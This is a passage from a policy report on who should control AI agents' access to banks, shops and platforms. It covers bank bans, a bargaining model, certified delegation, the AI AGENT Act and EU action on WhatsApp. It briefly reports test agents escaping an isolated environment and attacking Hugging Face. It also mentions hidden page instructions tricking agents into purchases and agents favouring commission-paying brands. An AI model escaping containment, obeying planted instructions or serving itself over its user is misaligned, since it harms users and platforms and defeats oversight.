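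Bills in New York would prohibit fees for data access and cover more kinds of accounts than the federal rule. A bill in Congress, the GUARD Financial Data Act, would keep screen scraping legal and stop banks from blocking it unless the customer opts out. Scraping is risky, but keeping it available would limit what banks can charge for API access, because an aggregator that found the API too expensive could scrape the bank's website instead.

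### Banks and AI agents

In October 2026, JPMorgan, Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab all said within a week that outside AI agents cannot move customers' money. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that Schwab was blocking Meta's Muse dozens of times a week. The banks still let authorized services read balances.

In November, JPMorgan was also blocking agents from making purchases with credit card details customers had given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). Muse never receives the card number when it buys from Walmart, so this policy may not affect those purchases. If it doesn't, customers have a reason to prefer shops with an official agent channel.

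Security is a good reason to treat reading an account differently from acting on it. An agent that misreads a balance can read it again, but if it sends $2,000 to a fraudster, the customer may never get the money back. Bank of America is working on liability rules with agent developers, which suggests that it takes the risk seriously and expects to allow some agents eventually.

But banks also have money at stake. Customers of JPMorgan, Wells Fargo and Bank of America keep roughly $1.6 trillion in accounts that earn them no interest, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026). If agents moved a tenth of that into accounts paying 3%, customers would earn $4.8 billion more a year, largely at the banks' expense. JPMorgan is building its own tool, Smart Cash, to move customers' spare cash, much as Amazon built its own shopping assistant while blocking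 others. Some smaller banks, which have fewer such deposits to lose and could gain new customers, are giving agents access to accounts, according to Yang's *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts*.

Banks are an imperfect guide to what shops will do. They earn little from advertising to account holders, so an app that reads a balance costs them little income, and their big losses come when an agent acts. Amazon can lose advertising income even when an agent only compares coffee machines, because the agent skips the advertisements. A shop with a large advertising business may therefore resist even the read-only access that banks accept. Security and profit both lead a bank to allow reading before acting, so the order in which banks grant access doesn't show which motive matters more, though at Amazon it might.

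Standardization was also easier for banks. Nine institutions held most of the UK's current accounts, and all of them recorded a date, an amount and a payee for each transaction. Millions of shops sell things as different as rice, prescriptions and concert seats. A regulator could more easily require a common format for order histories and receipts than for everything an agent might need to do in a shop.

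The apps' bargaining position is the part of this history most likely to recur. Screen scraping let the apps win millions of users without the banks' agreement, and cutting them off after that would have angered the banks' own customers. AI agents that can use ordinary websites could gain users in the same way. If shops learn to block them first, developers will have much less bargaining power than Plaid had.

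## Who should control access: the platform, the user or a certifier

In the EU and the UK, bank customers can give a licensed app access to their accounts even if the bank would rather not. Shoppers have no comparable right for their AI agents, so the shop mostly decides whether to admit them. Zhang and Xu ask what would change if the customer decided instead, or if the shop had to admit any agent that passed an independent check.

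### A bargain between three parties

The model has a user (U), an agent provider (A) and a platform (P). Each first invests in making the arrangement work, and none can get that investment back. The woman spells out her preferences and learns to check her agent's orders, the developer adapts the agent to the supermarket, and the supermarket improves its servers and fraud controls. They then bargain over the value the agent creates.

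The model splits that value among the three parties using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that gives each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties could join. V is the value all three create together, minus any harm the agent causes. UP, AP and UA are the values each pair could create without the third party, and a party on its own creates nothing.

U's share = (2V + UA + UP − 2·AP) / 6

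A's share = (2V + UA + AP − 2·UP) / 6

P's share = (2V + UP + AP − 2·UA) / 6

As an invented example, suppose V is $12. The woman and the supermarket could create $6 without the agent, because she can shop by hand. The developer and the supermarket could create $3 without her, perhaps through an assistant built into the shop. The value of UA depends on who controls access. If the supermarket can veto agents, the woman and her agent can do nothing there without its cooperation, so UA is zero. If she has a right to use an agent, the two of them can create some value through the ordinary website, so UA might be $3.

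| | User | Agent provider | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform can veto agents (UA = $0) | $4.00 | $2.50 | $5.50 |
| User has a right to use an agent (UA = $3) | $4.50 | $3.00 | $4.50 |

The developer's $2.50 is the average amount it adds across the six orders in which the three parties can join. It adds nothing in the two orders where it joins first. When it joins second, it adds nothing if the woman is already in, because of the veto, and $3 if the supermarket is. It adds $6 in each of the two orders where it joins last. The total is $15, which divided by six is $2.50.

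Taking away the veto moves $1 from the supermarket to the other two parties, but the total is still $12. Control affects the total when it changes what the parties invest beforehand.

### Hold-up and safety

Suppose the developer could spend 95 cents on an improvement that makes its agent 20% more valuable everywhere. V would rise from $12 to $14.40 and AP from $3 to $3.60. If the woman has a right to use the agent, UA would also rise from $3 to $3.60.

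Because of hold-up, the developer's share would rise by only 90 cents under the veto, so it wouldn't make the improvement. If the woman had the right to use an agent, the developer's share would rise by $1, and it would make the improvement.

A right to use an agent solves only part of the problem. The improvement is worth $2.40 to the three parties together, but the developer gets at most $1 of that under either rule, so the developer would not make the improvement if it cost $1.50.

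Safety measures have the same problem. The developer's share includes only a third of V, so a measure that prevents $1.20 of expected harm is worth 40 cents to it. It won't spend 50 cents on the measure, even though doing so would leave the group 70 cents better off. Zhang and Xu therefore argue that an unconditional right to use agents would leave some safety costs uncovered.

That worry is sensible, but in their model it isn't a reason to prefer the veto. The developer gets the same third of the benefit under both rules, and in the main simulation the expected harm is slightly lower without the veto because the developer invests more. A veto is useful in practice because it lets a platform turn away an agent it considers dangerous. In the model, the platform never does this because the parties always reach a deal. The model also assumes that the three parties bear all the harm, but a badly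 behaved agent might leak a message from the woman's sister, who has no part in the bargain.

### Certified delegation

Zhang and Xu propose a conditional right, which they call certified delegation. A certifier publishes a maximum level of risk. The platform can't refuse an agent within that limit merely because the agent is software, but it can still refuse one that exceeds the limit.

To be certified, an agent would need the user's explicit authorization, which the user could withdraw at any time. It would also have to keep logs, stay within limits on its requests, and collect only the data it needs. Certification would depend on the task, so an agent approved to compare products would need separate approval to pay for them. The platform could still suspend a certified agent that broke the rules, but it would have to give reasons that someone outside the platform could review.

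The certifier could be the platform, a government agency or an independent auditor. A platform knows its own systems best, but it may refuse to certify agents that compete with its own. Amazon, for example, would be judging rivals of Alexa for Shopping. A government agency has legal authority and no assistant to sell, but it may be too slow to keep up with new agents and new attacks. Zhang and Xu consider independent auditors under public oversight more attractive where a platform competes with the agents, though their model doesn't determine who should certify.

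Certifiers will also make mistakes. A certifier that wants to be very sure an agent is safe has to apply a stricter standard than the published one, which shuts out some safe agents. A more lenient certifier lets in some dangerous ones. So the system needs an appeals process for developers and continued monitoring of agents that have passed.

### How far to trust the model

Zhang and Xu simulated the three arrangements using values they chose to illustrate the mechanism, not values estimated from a real market. "Ideal" in the table means the investments that would give the three parties the largest combined benefit.

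| | Developer's investment | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Platform veto | 1.01 | 8.78 |
| User's right | 1.08 | 8.99 |
| Certified delegation | 1.96 | 9.86 |
| Ideal | 1.89 | 10.90 |

The output figures published with these results don't match the paper's formula, which gives about 16.8 for the ideal case instead of 12.39. Recalculating welfare from the listed investments changes the numbers somewhat but not the ranking.

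Removing the veto barely raises the developer's investment. Certification nearly doubles it, mostly because the developer has to invest that much to pass. Certification helps so much because the model uses a single number for everything the developer spends, so money spent on safety also makes the agent better at shopping. In the paper's simulated shopping market, about 99% of the combined benefit from more productive investment and lower risk comes from the investment. In practice, audit logs may make an agent safer without making it better at shopping, in which case certification would achieve much less.

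The standard also has to be about right. In the main simulation, certification beats both alternatives over only 17% of the range of standards tested. At the best standard, the developer wouldn't choose to qualify without a further incentive, such as a subsidy or lower access fees.

The model leaves out one direct reason for platforms to invest less when they lose the veto. It assumes that the platform's investment doesn't affect what the woman and her agent can do alone. But a browser agent uses the supermarket's website, so investing in a faster and more reliable site helps the agent even if the supermarket objects to the agent.

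Suppose the supermarket could spend $1 to make its site 20% more valuable, raising V, UP and AP by a fifth. In the model, its share would rise by $1.10 with or without the veto, so it would invest. If UA also rose by a fifth, its share would rise by only 90 cents without the veto, so it wouldn't invest. The model leaves out this rise in UA, and including it could reverse the simulations' result that platforms invest slightly more when users have the right to use agents.

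These objections don't defeat the hold-up argument, which assumes only that a platform can change its terms after others have spent money. The model gives much weaker support for the claim that certification would make everyone better off.

### The argument for a right to delegate

Pattison and colleagues start from the user's rights instead of investment. They defend three principles.

The first is delegation, the idea that someone who may use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent. On this view, blocking the agent blocks the user, because the agent claims no new right of its own. It exercises the user's right, much as a relative who makes medical decisions for an unconscious patient exercises the patient's authority.

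Platforms can stop customers from lending their accounts to other people, but Pattison and colleagues argue that lending one to an agent is different. A friend who borrows an account might otherwise have paid for one, while an agent would never be a customer. This argument works for the woman's groceries but less well for business software, where an agent that replaces employees also replaces their paid accounts.

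Under the second principle, transparency, platforms should disclose which agents they block and why, and agents should disclose what they are and whom they act for. If a person could visit a site anonymously, for example to check the price of rice, an agent could show that someone has authorized it without revealing who.

The third is proportional restriction. A restriction must address a concrete risk, there must be no milder measure that would work as well, and its costs must not outweigh its benefits. For example, if agents overload the supermarket's servers, it should try limiting their requests before banning them. A platform wouldn't have to wait for an accident, because safety tests that reveal a credible danger would count as evidence. But protecting its competitive position wouldn't justify a restriction.

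These principles still allow some bans. In March 2026, an AI agent called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia and writing new articles, until volunteers noticed and banned it. Pattison and colleagues accept the ban because hundreds of such agents could overwhelm the people who review edits. They also accept that some places, such as support groups, may exist specifically for humans.

Parts of this wouldn't need a new law. Pattison and colleagues suggest that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could treat secret blocking as deceptive if it affects which services people pay for. A shop that openly refuses agents would be much harder to challenge this way.

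### The platforms' case

Platforms can answer that they own their servers and may choose whom to serve. US competition law mostly supports this position. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court held that companies generally have no duty to help their competitors. Pattison and colleagues concede that this makes an antitrust case against a platform difficult, but they want to change the law, so current law doesn't refute their argument. They also point out that users already rely on screen readers and ad blockers without asking each website's permission.

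Ownership is still a good reason to limit what a law can require. Requiring the supermarket to let the woman's agent press the same buttons she can is much less intrusive than requiring it to build and maintain a new interface for all developers.

The security argument became harder to dismiss in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes an investigation that found about 700 agents carried out the attack. Those agents weren't acting on behalf of users, so the attack is weak evidence of how often a shopping agent would do harm. But it shows why a platform must be able to cut off agents quickly, without waiting for a regulator's approval.

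Platforms also worry about who pays for agents' mistakes. A customer who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" may get a far more expensive room than she wanted, and she may complain first to the hotel or the booking site. A platform that is free to refuse agents can require developers to accept liability as a condition of access, as banks do in their contracts with financial apps. If a law removes the right to refuse without assigning liability, the platform loses that leverage but still has to deal with the complaints.

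Zhang and Xu suggest holding developers responsible when their agents exceed their instructions, platforms when they arbitrarily exclude certified agents, and users when they give fraudulent orders. Developers of high-risk agents might also have to carry insurance. This would answer much of the platforms' objection, although people could still easily disagree about what an instruction like "switch to cheaper brands if necessary" allows.

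### Is lost advertising a reason to block agents?

Pattison and colleagues tentatively suggest that protecting advertising income may not be a legitimate reason to block agents. They reason that people can legally use ad blockers, and that an agent has the same effect on a site's income.

The comparison with ad blockers does not fully support giving users control over access. People may install ad blockers, but websites may also refuse to show a page until the visitor turns the blocker off. The law allows both, so it offers no precedent for making a site serve visitors who skip its advertisements.

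The share of visits that come from agents matters too. Suppose a recipe site earns 2 cents in advertising from each human visit and spends 1 cent per visit on writing and hosting. If agents that see no advertisements make up 10% of its visits, it earns an average of 1.8 cents per visit and still makes a comfortable profit. If they make up 60%, it earns 0.8 cents and loses money. Agents might replace most of a site's human readers, which ad blockers have never come close to doing.

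Pattison and colleagues partly accept this. They say their principles would permit cost-based restrictions if advertising income fell before sites had time to replace it. They also expect agents to make small payments practical, because an agent can decide whether a recipe is worth a cent without bothering its user.

Lost advertising is a real cost, but their own test of proportionality suggests that a fee, such as the supermarket's $1.10 per agent order, is usually a better answer than a ban because it harms users less. A site should be able to block agents that won't pay, and a small site that can't collect payments may have no milder option. A dominant marketplace has a weaker case for a ban, since it could easily collect a fee. But it would also be tempted to exaggerate its losses, so somebody else would need to check the fee.

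### The AI AGENT Act

A bill in the US Senate combines a right to delegate with registration and certification. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released a draft on June 29, 2026, and introduced the bill on July 21 as S. 5051. According to his office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), the bill would let trusted agents securely access major platforms and require those agents to act in users' best interests.

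The bill is a long way from becoming law. The official record, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), lists Warner as the only sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Commerce Committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, a senator will have to introduce it again.

The introduced bill has the same title and length (25 pages) as the draft, and Davis Wright Tremaine's account of it matches the draft on the main duties. The wording may still differ, so the specific numbers and procedures below come from the draft, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026).

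**Duties on platforms.** The draft covers platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. That probably includes Amazon and Walmart, but not a regional supermarket. These platforms would have to maintain an interface that let an agent shop, post and change account settings on the same terms as the agent's user. A platform with its own agent would have to offer competing agents functionally equivalent access. Amazon could no longer give Alexa for Shopping access while blocking Muse, if Muse met the rules.

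The platform could set security standards but would have to file them with the FTC, which would publish them. If Amazon decided that Muse fell short, it would have to explain why to Meta and the FTC and give Meta time to fix the problem. The draft sets that time at 14 days, but in brackets, which usually mean that a detail is still open to change. Amazon could keep Muse out in the meantime, and Meta could appeal to the FTC.

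A platform could charge agents that make more than a reasonable number of requests. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* gives the example of an agent that checks a price thousands of times an hour. The fee would have to be proportional to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access, a list that doesn't include lost advertising. If the law covered the woman's supermarket, the supermarket might recover its 20 cents of extra costs per agent order, but it would still be 90 cents worse off than if it blocked her agent. The draft largely adopts Pattison and colleagues' view of advertising without arguing for it.

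**Duties on agents.** An agent would have to protect the user's data, follow her directions, act with reasonable care, and keep records she could see. It couldn't benefit itself at her expense or hand her authority to another company's agent without her permission. She couldn't sign these protections away in the terms of service.

An agent also couldn't use the user's data for advertising or profiling. That would matter a great deal to Meta, which could sell Muse as a subscription but couldn't use a customer's diaper orders to choose her Instagram ads. Warner's office says that ads based on the current request, and perhaps sales commissions, might still be allowed as long as the user's interests come first.

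Every provider would have to register with the FTC before its agents could use the required interfaces. Warner's office wants the registry to keep out malicious apps that pose as helpful ones, and cites the personality quiz that collected Facebook data for the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica. A provider could initially register by stating that it complies. The FTC or a certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate it, and the FTC could later remove a provider that broke the rules.

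Certification would create a presumption that an agent complies, which the FTC could still overturn. This resembles certified delegation but differs in two ways. An agent gains access through registration rather than certification, so it might work in customers' accounts for months before anyone evaluates it. The duties also apply whether or not the agent is certified.

The draft tries to keep certifiers independent by excluding any that gets most of its revenue from a single platform or agent provider, or is owned or controlled by one. But five platforms could each provide a fifth of a certifier's revenue without breaking that rule.

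### Gaps in the bill

The bill doesn't deal with agents that work in the user's own browser. Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as giving agents a separate way in, with its own security rules. It is unclear whether a platform that provides this access could then block browser agents completely. If it could, developers would no longer have browser agents as a fallback, which limits what a platform can charge. The bill could include a fallback like the one in the EU's bank rules.

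The draft also doesn't settle when an agent's purchase binds the user, or who pays if hidden instructions on a page trick the agent into buying something. It sets up a group of federal agencies to propose ways to keep agents' fraud and mistakes from harming businesses and the government. That postpones the question of who would bear the losses, and platforms would have to admit agents without knowing the answer.

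Some of the duties may be impossible to verify at present. Goodman (2026) points out in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* that a log can list what an agent did, but there is no reliable way yet to record why. If the woman's agent chooses a more expensive coffee, the log could be the same whether the agent wrongly guessed that she cares about quality or favored a brand that pays its developer a commission.

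Goodman also doubts that the FTC is independent enough to run the registry. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire commissioners of independent agencies. An administration could therefore press the FTC to favor one company's agent or remove another's. A registry gives the government its own veto over agents, which is a reason to prefer several certifiers and a right to go to court.

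The rules could also burden individuals. The draft counts a person who runs an agent only for herself as a provider, so someone with an open-source agent on her laptop would have to register with the FTC before the agent could use a platform's interface. A short exemption for personal use, with a low spending limit, would avoid most of that burden.

### WhatsApp and EU competition law

European authorities have already intervened against a platform that shut out rival AI services. In October 2025, Meta changed the terms of WhatsApp's interface for businesses to ban general-purpose AI assistants. Airlines and shops could still use AI to answer their customers, but ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot had to leave WhatsApp by January 15, 2026, while Meta's own assistant stayed.

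Meta said that the interface was meant for businesses serving customers and that chatbots put a heavy load on it. Italy's competition authority nevertheless ordered Meta in December 2025 to suspend the ban in Italy during its investigation. The European Commission opened its own case that month for the rest of the European Economic Area. In February 2026, it told Meta that it intended to order temporary access because rivals might suffer lasting harm before the investigation ended.

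In March, Meta offered to admit rival assistants in Europe for 12 months, for a fee of roughly 5 to 13 euro cents per message. A user who received 20 replies a day would cost the assistant's developer about €30 to €80 a month, more than many AI subscriptions bring in. A fee that high could keep out most free assistants almost as well as the ban did, so an order to grant access achieves little unless someone also reviews the price. The Commission had not yet reached a final decision.

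The WhatsApp case is about a company's right to offer a service on a platform, whereas the woman's agent would act inside her own account. Zhang and Xu treat these as separate questions. An order that let people chat with ChatGPT on WhatsApp wouldn't give an agent the right to read a user's conversations. They also advise more caution with messaging than with shopping, because an agent that summarizes a family chat also reads messages from relatives who never agreed to it.

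The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules in advance for the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. It doesn't contain a general right to use an AI agent. In January 2026, the Commission began proceedings to specify how Google must give rival AI services access to Android features that its own Gemini uses, and how it must share search data with competitors, including chatbot providers. The proceedings were due to take six months. Goodman warns that the DMA's interoperability rules have been hard to enforce against Apple and Meta, so it may take years for a formal duty to produce a usable interface.

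The DMA's rules on personal data may be more useful to shoppers. A gatekeeper must give users free and continuous access to the data they generate on its service, and must give the same access to third parties they authorize. Amazon's marketplace is covered, so a European customer could let an AI company read her order history. The rules don't require Amazon to accept orders from that company's agent.
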